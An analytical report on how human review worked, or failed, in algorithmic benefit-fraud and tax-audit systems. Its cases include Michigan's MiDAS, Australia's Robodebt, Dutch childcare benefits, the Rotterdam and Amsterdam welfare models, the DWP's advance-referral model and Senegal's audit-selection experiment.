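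The odds that a finding survived the review were about seven times as high when an investigator had been involved. If the two groups of cases had started out alike, that would be a bigger improvement than the first reviewer achieves in the worked example at the start. But nobody assigned cases to the groups at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigator group as cases that involved staff and contact with the claimant. The computer-only group therefore probably contained more people who had never received the questionnaire, and their findings would have been weaker whoever decided them. That would exaggerate the investigators' contribution. If the agency tended to send its hardest cases to investigators, the comparison would understate it.

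The review also covered only people who received a fraud penalty. It left out cases that investigators cleared, so the figures cannot show how many false accusations they stopped or how much real fraud they let through.

The line between the groups is uncertain. The agency put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 30,000 in January 2017, about 28,000 in May and 22,589 in August, and did not explain the change in its announcements. A case in the court record suggests why sorting them was difficult. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had decided the case of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log marked the decisive changes "batch", meaning an automatic step, and they took place within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

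The agency later withdrew about 9,900 fraud findings that it classified as having gone to an investigator. That count does not depend on how similar these findings were to those that had not, but it would change if the agency had classified the findings differently.

### Why wrong findings got past the investigators

Staff could carry out any stage of a MiDAS case except generating the questionnaire, but they might do very little. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the fraud cases. Within about four hours, the system had decided and closed them. The software companies that the claimants sued still counted Pak's cases as decided by human examiners.

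When staff did make the decision, they used the same "logic trees" as the software. These were the agency's own rules, and they required a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply. In Michelle Davison's case, for example, employees' names appear beside all but one of the entries in her log for the period. The agency sent the questionnaire to an old address, and its first notice of determination came back undelivered. She phoned in December 2014 with her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

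The agency's process built in correlated errors, because reviewers who had to apply the same rule as the computer to the same information would reach the same answer.

The agency's interim report on the staff-involved cases gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that in 72% of them, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 a week for the whole quarter, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of pay. An investigator could have found the mistake by asking the employer for weekly figures, though the agency says employers often would not supply them.

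A further 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already held information that had arrived after the decision. A closer look at the same file would therefore not have exposed most of these errors, because the necessary information was not in it.

A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings when the federal labour department disallowed averaging and no weekly wages were available, and those reversals don't establish what the claimant had earned. The 44% is a sound enough measure of unsupported fraud findings, but it would greatly overstate how many people had been paid correctly.

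Pressure from above may have made staff less willing to clear people. The consulting firm CSG, which advised the agency on the system, recommended that it "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG also proposed that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner who disagreed need a manager's approval. The agency went further and let the software decide.

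### The check that Australia removed

For years before the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year compliance officers took the files with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies, about 20,000 in all, and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required employers to say exactly what they had paid and when. The Royal Commission into the scheme describes this process in its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

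Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It used the employer's annual figure as the main evidence of income, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. If the recipient did not explain the discrepancy, or agreed that the annual figure was right, the system divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

Australian benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other half. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns her A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. Averaging would have been harmless for someone on a steady wage all year, but many recipients were on benefit because their work was irregular.

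Robodebt made recipients disprove debts that officers would previously have had to establish. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website told people to keep them for only six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In its pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so it could have expected to average the income of most of the people it wrote to. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

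In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. Its officers used to examine about that many files in a year, so they could not have checked every notice as they had before. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this online phase.

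Returning staff to the process did not remove the error. In a manual version the department had run in 2015, staff handled the cases but still raised a debt from the annual figure if nobody replied. After the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries and continued to average the annual figure. Most reviews date from this later period. In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews in the online phase and about 929,000 in the two phases that followed.

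In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A policy adviser also warned that the resulting debts could be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

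Later checks depended on what the departments chose to supply. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services first gave him a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort. It produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and gave an explanation that the Commission calls untrue in its overview. He concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion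 in debts.

### Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimates of income and hours of care, and the tax authority settles the amount later. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on earlier applications to give new ones a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores.

In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the childcare benefit risk model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who did the manual check received no information about why an application had scored highly.

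An official who knows that a family was scored as high-risk, but not why, does not know what to check. If the score is high because of an outdated address, the official has no reason to check the address. If it is high partly because the mother is not Dutch, the official cannot discount it for that reason. Withholding the reasons might have made the check more independent if staff had also been unaware of the score, as the investigators who visit homes in Allegheny County are, but the Dutch officials knew the case was high-risk.

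The model was only one way that families came under suspicion. Many of those who suffered most were suspected through group investigations of childminding agencies, in which the tax authority stopped payments to an agency's clients all at once. The affair as a whole is therefore weaker evidence of the model's error rate than people often assume.

The recovery rule made errors very costly for parents. The parliamentary committee that examined the affair described it in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) as an all-or-nothing approach. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the benefit for the entire year. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of its own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have owed a few hundred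 euros at most.

The harm here came from the consequences of a correct finding, so a more careful file check would not have prevented it. The official who noticed the missing €300 would have been right about the facts, and the case would count as a success when measuring precision.

### What each human step lacked

Review was missing altogether in some of these cases and nominal in others. The table sets out the main gap in each.

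| System | Basis for suspicion | Human step before the decision | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, computer alone | Mismatch between wages and claims | None that affected the finding | A reviewer |
| MiDAS, with an investigator | The same mismatch | Staff applied the agency's logic trees | Weekly wages, often the claimant's account, and freedom to depart from the rules |
| Robodebt, online phase | Averaged annual income | None in calculating or notifying the debt | A reviewer |
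| Dutch childcare benefit | Trained model | Staff checked the highest scores | The reason for the score, and scope to limit the debt |

A shortage of time is harder to document, because these accounts give caseloads and backlogs but not the time officials spent on each file. Robodebt's weekly volume was so high that the old workforce almost certainly could not have checked each case individually as it had before. In Michigan, a September 2014 report by CSG, quoted in Government Technology, found that older cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were more complicated than new ones. Staff in that situation have a reason to accept whatever the rule produces, though no one has measured how far this explains the 44%.

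A reviewer who has met the person and knows the facts can still lack the authority to correct a result. Australia now uses an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set support for older people at home. It estimates need rather than the risk of fraud. An assessor enters the data but cannot change the result, even if they consider it clinically wrong. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the federal ombudsman criticised this in 2026 and doubted that a new procedure for referring errors to the health department would be enough. More training or time would improve the data assessors enter but would not let them correct the result.

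### The errors that reached appeal

Appeals correct little when few people use them, as Michigan's figures show. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total, were resolved on appeal. The agency later overturned 43,928 findings among the rest, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. That is almost nine wrong or unsupported findings for every case resolved on appeal.

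In Michigan, not appealing a fraud finding was little evidence of guilt. The state auditor found that fraud was upheld in 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When the agency reviewed findings that nobody had appealed, it upheld 15% of those made by computer alone. The two figures may cover different mixes of cases, but if innocent people had appealed and guilty ones hadn't, the second should have been much higher.

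Many claimants had no real chance to object. The system examined claims up to six years old, so it contacted people who had long since stopped using their online accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion in the same lawsuit that the questionnaires gave no reason for the suspicion. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that a late appeal was possible for good cause. Some claimants said they learned of the accusation only when the government took their tax refund. Those who did appeal joined a queue that exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

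Australians who appealed Robodebt decisions often won, but the scheme continued. Between 2016 and 2022, the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in around 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department saw no grounds to challenge his ruling and complied with it in that case, but continued to average other people's income.

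The department could do this because first-level decisions were not published. A successful challenge would have helped the department, but any challenge would have taken the question to a level where decisions usually were published. In May 2018 a recommendation against one such challenge warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official in charge of the department's internal reviews told the Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on the method.

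Until October 2019, the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest court for such disputes, applied the same all-or-nothing reading of the law as the tax authority. Parents who understood the decision, met the deadline and argued their case could therefore still lose.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal publish them. Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that must publish important decisions and report systemic problems to ministers, and that can order an agency to attend a hearing. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Kyrou is more confident in the reforms, although he concedes that a department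 could still avoid an unwelcome ruling by offering to settle the case.

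## Welfare investigations in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the United Kingdom

Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain's DWP used trained models to choose whom to check and left each decision about money to an official, whereas Michigan and Australia let computers issue debts. But by the time an official decides, the person has already gone through the check, which can mean a short wait for a loan or a search of their home. A correct decision can't undo that, so the model's selections matter even if every final decision is right.

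### How Rotterdam ranked its recipients

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Lighthouse Reports. The investigative newsroom obtained the model and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. The model calculated a score between 0 and 1 from 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on matters such as attitude and appearance. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year.

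In some investigations, investigators only checked bank statements and proof of address. In others, they visited people's homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small mistakes could lead to a lower benefit, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

Rotterdam's model was only modestly better than random selection at finding violations. When the city investigated randomly chosen recipients, it found violations in about 21% of cases, and its internal evaluation rated the model as 50% more accurate. If that means 50% more investigations found a violation, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 would find none. The 315 would include honest mistakes, because the city's label for fraud also covered unintentional violations.

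Lighthouse Reports gives no figures for how many people officials removed from the list before investigating. Where they removed nobody, the investigation was the first human check, so officials could clear people only by investigating them.

### How investigators' findings became training data

Rotterdam's investigators also influenced later scores, because the city labelled each person they investigated "yes fraud" or "no fraud" and retrained the model every year with new data. Training produced 500 decision trees, each of which used up to nine questions about a person and corrected some of the earlier trees' errors. The model therefore picked up whatever distinguished people with a recorded violation from the others, whether the difference came from the recipients' behaviour or from how the city investigated them.

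Suppose that 20% of people with good Dutch and 20% of people with poor Dutch have broken a rule. Investigators correctly record violations for 20% of the first group, but they record them for 30% of the second because they mistake badly completed forms for attempts to hide something. A model trained on these records would rate people with poor Dutch as one and a half times as risky, so the city would investigate more of them. Investigators would again record violations for 30% of them, which would seem to confirm the scores. The precision figures would not reveal the problem, because they would include every mistaken finding as a success.

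The way Rotterdam selected people for investigation could distort the training data even if investigators never made a mistake. The city used random selection, anonymous tips and themed investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, among other methods. Lighthouse Reports points out that if tips uncover more violations than themed investigations, and more women than men come to the city's attention through tips, the model will wrongly associate women with violations. Suppose 60% of tips and 20% of themed investigations lead to a violation. If two thirds of the investigated women and one third of the investigated men came from tips, the data would show violations by 47% of the women and 33% of the men, even if women and men in the city broke the rules equally often. Investigating more people from one group would not by itself raise the share of them with violations.

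Random checks can correct this second distortion but not the first, because the same investigators judge the randomly chosen people. Rotterdam investigated a random sample but mixed the results with the rest of its data. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in the random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative dataset would have included about 880, and age was by far the most important variable in the model.

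Caseworkers' judgement also affected the scores through their notes. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment recorded under headings such as "attitude", and Lighthouse Reports found in one test that this slightly raised their scores. It couldn't measure how much bias came from the investigators' findings, because the city withheld the fraud labels.

### Who received high scores in Rotterdam

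Lighthouse Reports compared the model's scores for people with and without a given characteristic, such as having children. It also made copies of the data, changed only one characteristic for everyone and scored them again. It classed a score as high-risk if it was in the top 10% of the training data.

Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. When Lighthouse Reports changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Changing everyone's gender from male to female made a high-risk score 1.25 times as likely, and changing their Dutch language skills from good to poor made it 2.2 times as likely. When Lighthouse Reports changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five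 times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man.

These tests show what raised a person's score, but not how often the model was wrong about each group. For example, younger recipients might break the rules more often, and Lighthouse Reports had no outcomes by group to check this.

Rotterdam's audit office had already raised some of the same concerns, including that the use of fluency in Dutch as a variable could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the auditors also found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The Dutch government gave a milder summary in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, saying the audit office had found that the city paid attention to ethical principles when using algorithms, but that this was not yet widespread.

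Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city later accepted Lighthouse Reports' general findings and said it had changed the selection of variables four times but could not remove the bias. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, although it noted that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy.

### Amsterdam's tests before launch

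Amsterdam tested its own model, Smart Check, for bias before using it on real cases. Smart Check scored new welfare applications rather than existing recipients. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

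The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and number of registered addresses, but not their gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so its scores could repeat investigators' mistakes, as Rotterdam's could.

For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and judged whether each was worth investigating. The city treated these judgements as correct, though it admitted they were open to interpretation. The test could therefore show where the model's results differed from the investigators' judgements, but not where those judgements were wrong.

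Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
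| Share not worth investigating among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the last is worse for Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. This is possible because the city considered a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The percentages imply a share of about 60% in these data, compared with 47% for Dutch applications. When these shares differ, making one measure equal generally makes another less equal. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

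The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

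Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising these broad groups could leave bias against smaller ones, such as women with a migrant background. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had called for the project to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

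### The Smart Check pilot

In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, the model labelled each application as worth investigating or not and showed which data had led to the label. An enforcement employee then checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. Staff could also send unflagged applications to investigators, giving them a chance to catch false negatives.

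The city gave staff training and written instructions to counter automation bias. In principle, these staff were much better placed to correct the model than the Dutch childcare benefit officials, who knew that a family had a high score but not why.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations during the pilot, while the chance that a flagged application was worth investigating barely changed from the usual process. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

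The model probably flagged more people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports argues that raising the threshold would have solved this problem but that the new bias is harder to explain.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the errors is better supported, because it uses the city's own counts for each group, while the platform gives no figures. Those counts also have problems, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of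 the analysis.

Both accounts also lack a comparison that isolates the model's effect. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so no applications were selected in the usual way at the same time. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications, which may refer to the enforcement employee's check. If the only comparison is with earlier months, some of the difference could come from a change in who applied.

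The pilot was also small for detecting bias, so the city had reason to call the result inconclusive. Suppose it covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because of this uncertainty. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

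Amsterdam then returned to selection by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that this was also a choice to use a biased process. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart argued that the city had not shown enough benefit from the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, an objection that did not depend on caseworkers being fair.

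### How the DWP refers requests for advances

DWP says that the employee who reviews a request for a Universal Credit advance sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made the referral, whereas Amsterdam showed its staff this information. The department also mixes a random control group in with the model's referrals. Like the investigators in Allegheny County, these officials can't defer to a score because they don't see one, but they may still treat a referral as a sign of trouble, especially if most referrals come from the model.

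The department claims that the model is about three times as effective as random selection, based on a comparison of staff decisions in the two groups. It counts a referral as correct if the official refused the advance, so refusing a legitimate claimant who couldn't produce the right document would count as a success for the model. The model is also trained on the outcomes of past advances, so a wrong refusal can affect later scores, much as a wrong finding could in Rotterdam. Training on decisions about the randomly chosen requests could help limit the effects of past selection, but DWP withholds details of its training data.

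The model's direct savings are small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which DWP's most senior civil servant said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, an article on a National Audit Office report, puts the figure at £4.4 million. DWP credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in advances fraud, but most of that fall must have come from other controls. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model scores almost a million requests a year. On these figures, the model flags and staff then refuse roughly one in 400 scored requests.

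The number of legitimate claimants the model delays is much harder to estimate, because DWP withholds how widely it uses the model. The published figures allow a rough illustration. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for between zero and 7.5% of the money it pays in advances. If staff refused 7.5% of the randomly chosen requests and three times that share, 22.5%, of those the model referred, the 7,000 refusals would imply about 31,000 referrals, of which staff approved 24,000 after a review. If they refused only 2% of the random requests, the same calculation would give nearly 110,000 approvals after a review.

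### Unequal delay after a correct decision

DWP was slow to publish evidence on which groups the model refers. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, criticised the department for saying that unpublished results raised no "immediate concerns". The charity later used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic the department examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

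Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department agreed to publish its analysis.

In July 2025, DWP published an assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. DWP says in one place that staff were no more likely to refuse non-UK nationals after a referral, and in another that staff were less likely to refuse them. The model referred claimants over 44 more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a smaller share of the older claimants they reviewed. Claimants under 35, couples and people who reported an illness had higher rates of both referral and refusal.

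DWP regards a higher referral rate for a group as a good sign if the group's refusal rate is higher too, because the model then seems to be finding more fraud in that group. But this test doesn't measure how many legitimate claimants wait. The hypothetical figures below are per 10,000 requests from each group, assuming that staff always decide correctly.

| Group | Referred | Refused | Approved after review |
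|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Referred more often, refused equally often | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Referred more often, refused less often | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Referred more often, refused more often | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Every legitimate claimant in the table gets the money, but those in the last three groups are more likely to wait for it. DWP's findings establish this pattern for non-UK nationals and older claimants even without the exact figures. If a group has more referrals and an equal or smaller share of them ends in refusal, more of its requests must be approved after a review. For couples, younger claimants and people who report an illness, whether this pattern holds depends on the exact rates. The last row shows how a group's result could count as good under DWP's test even though more of its legitimate claimants were delayed. The same result would count as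 unfair under Amsterdam's chosen measure.

The human decision, DWP's "ultimate safeguard", can prevent a wrongful refusal, but it happens too late to prevent an unnecessary review. The table's figures also hold only if officials make no mistakes. If staff wrongly refuse some legitimate requests, groups that are referred more often will also face that risk more often, and DWP will count the mistakes as fraud that the model found.

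The department argues that the delay is short. The median wait for requests that staff approve after a referral is one day longer than for requests that the system approves automatically. But the department doesn't say how long the slowest reviews take or whether some groups wait longer than others. A one-day delay is a much smaller burden than a home visit in Rotterdam, but people ask for advances because they need money before their first benefit payment.

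DWP also points out that a refusal doesn't stop someone from requesting another advance or end their main Universal Credit claim. It used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, so the model may have reduced the total burden even though the remaining burden is distributed unequally. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

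In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into possible nationality discrimination in Universal Credit advances. According to its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reviewed existing research and reports, sought assurance from DWP and took no further action.

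## Tax audit selection in Senegal and the United States

A tax inspector with a year's list of firms to audit can leave some files unopened, whereas a British official who receives a flagged request for an advance has to approve or refuse it. An experiment in Senegal measured how often inspectors failed to open the files of firms that a risk score had selected, compared with firms they or their managers had chosen. The evidence from the United States concerns audit results. The share of audits that find nothing to correct is a rough measure of the false positives that got past every earlier check.

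### An audit programme split in half

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every audit at their own discretion. According to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the experiment, the inspectors tended to avoid small firms and recently audited firms, but they followed no formula.

The tax authority does two kinds of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's tax returns and any outside records from the office, and the firm may never find out. In a full audit, a team visits the firm, sometimes for several weeks. In both, the inspector sends the firm a list of any suspected irregularities and reconsiders it after the firm replies. A firm that doesn't reply within 30 days legally accepts the findings, so a suspicion can become a debt because no one replied, as happened in Michigan.

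In the experiment, tax offices and inspectors first proposed their own cases without knowing which firms would be selected by risk score. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax centre by risk score and took about as many from the top as had been proposed. For desk audits, they also chose some firms at random. The table shows the numbers from the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2019).

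| Selected by | Full audits | Desk audits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority only | 150 | 278 |
| Score only | 151 | 285 |
| Both | 16 | 33 |
| Chance | 0 | 202 |
| *Total* | 317 | 798 |

The inspectors' choices of firms to audit rarely matched those based on the risk score. A committee then reviewed all the lists and removed some firms, mainly because they had recently been audited or were state-owned.

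The score came from a formula that the researchers could explain to inspectors. By the 2022 paper, it had ten indicators. Four were discrepancies between a firm's tax return and other records, such as declared sales of 40 million CFA francs in a year when customs recorded 90 million in imports. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Discrepancies counted for more, because a low margin can also come from a bad year or poor management. The researchers had also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, but it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simpler indicators.

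Inspectors knew which cases they or their managers had chosen. Their spreadsheets labelled all the others "New methods", whether they were selected by the score or at random. The researchers put each inspector's desk audits in random order, and the head of the tax authority urged staff to follow that order, but the researchers couldn't enforce it.

### Fewer audits and less evasion

According to the revised abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits selected by the score. Those audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

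The results have changed considerably over the life of the project.

| Version | Likelihood that inspectors acted on the score's selections | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 4 points lower | No significant difference in amount |
| 2024 abstract | Lower | Similar amount |
| First 2025 abstract | 18 points lower | 89% less |
| Revised abstract | 17 points lower | 47% less |

The 2022 paper used incomplete data on audit results, which the researchers planned to replace with records digitised by hand. That may explain why later estimates differ so much from the early ones, but it doesn't explain the change from 89% to 47%. The version of the paper at the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, still has Bachas and colleagues' earlier figures, and the revised abstract gives no reason for the new ones.

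Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in the main text and ten randomly chosen ones from the appendix. Their check shows that the researchers' code and data produce the paper's results, but not which choice changed the estimate. Outsiders can't easily find out, because most of the data in the reproducibility package (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) are confidential. A few very large cases may account for much of the evasion, in which case a small change in how the researchers treat them could change the total a lot.

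The completion gap has been more stable since 2025, but it may differ between full audits and desk audits. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that advises governments, says in *Intelligent taxation and AI* that the earlier 18-point figure refers to full audits. In the 2022 data, too, inspectors' reluctance was stronger for full audits, and the difference for desk audits was small.

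How to interpret the 47% depends on whether it includes audits that inspectors never carried out. Suppose inspectors completed 60 of every 100 audits on their own list and 43 of every 100 on the score's. If the 47% covers the whole lists, with unfinished audits counted as zeros, the missing audits would account for more than half of the gap, and each completed audit from the score's list would find about 26% less than one from the inspectors' list. If it covers only completed audits, the score's whole list would produce about 62% less than the inspectors'. The main problem would be unfinished audits in the first case and the score's selections in the second.

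In the 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reported that audits selected using the score were faster and needed less manpower. This can be true alongside the later cost finding, which seems to contradict it. If an audit takes 30% less staff time but finds 47% less evasion, it finds about 24% less evasion per day of work.

It is less surprising that corruption didn't fall. A formula can stop an inspector from leaving a friend's firm off the list or threatening to add someone else's, but the same inspectors still carried out the audits and decided what to report, so they could still bargain with a firm once an audit began. The trial's planned measures of corruption also relied on firms to report bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion, which they may prefer not to mention.

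### What the inspectors knew and the score did not

The small overlap between the two lists suggests that inspectors chose firms for reasons the score didn't capture. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), a set of slides from early in the project, describes how inspectors with this freedom can use informal knowledge about firms but may also misjudge cases, show bias or act corruptly. In the experiment, the inspectors' selections led to more detected evasion than the score's, at least on the later estimates.

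Some of the inspectors' advantage may have come from choosing bigger firms. In the 2022 data, the firms they selected had declared about 53% more turnover than those the score selected. If two firms hide the same share of their sales, an audit of the bigger one recovers more money. Low declared turnover raised a firm's risk score, which makes sense for finding firms that hide a large share of their income but not for finding the largest sums. Inspectors don't need private knowledge to see that a firm is large, so a formula designed to recover the most money might have closed part of the gap. But Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

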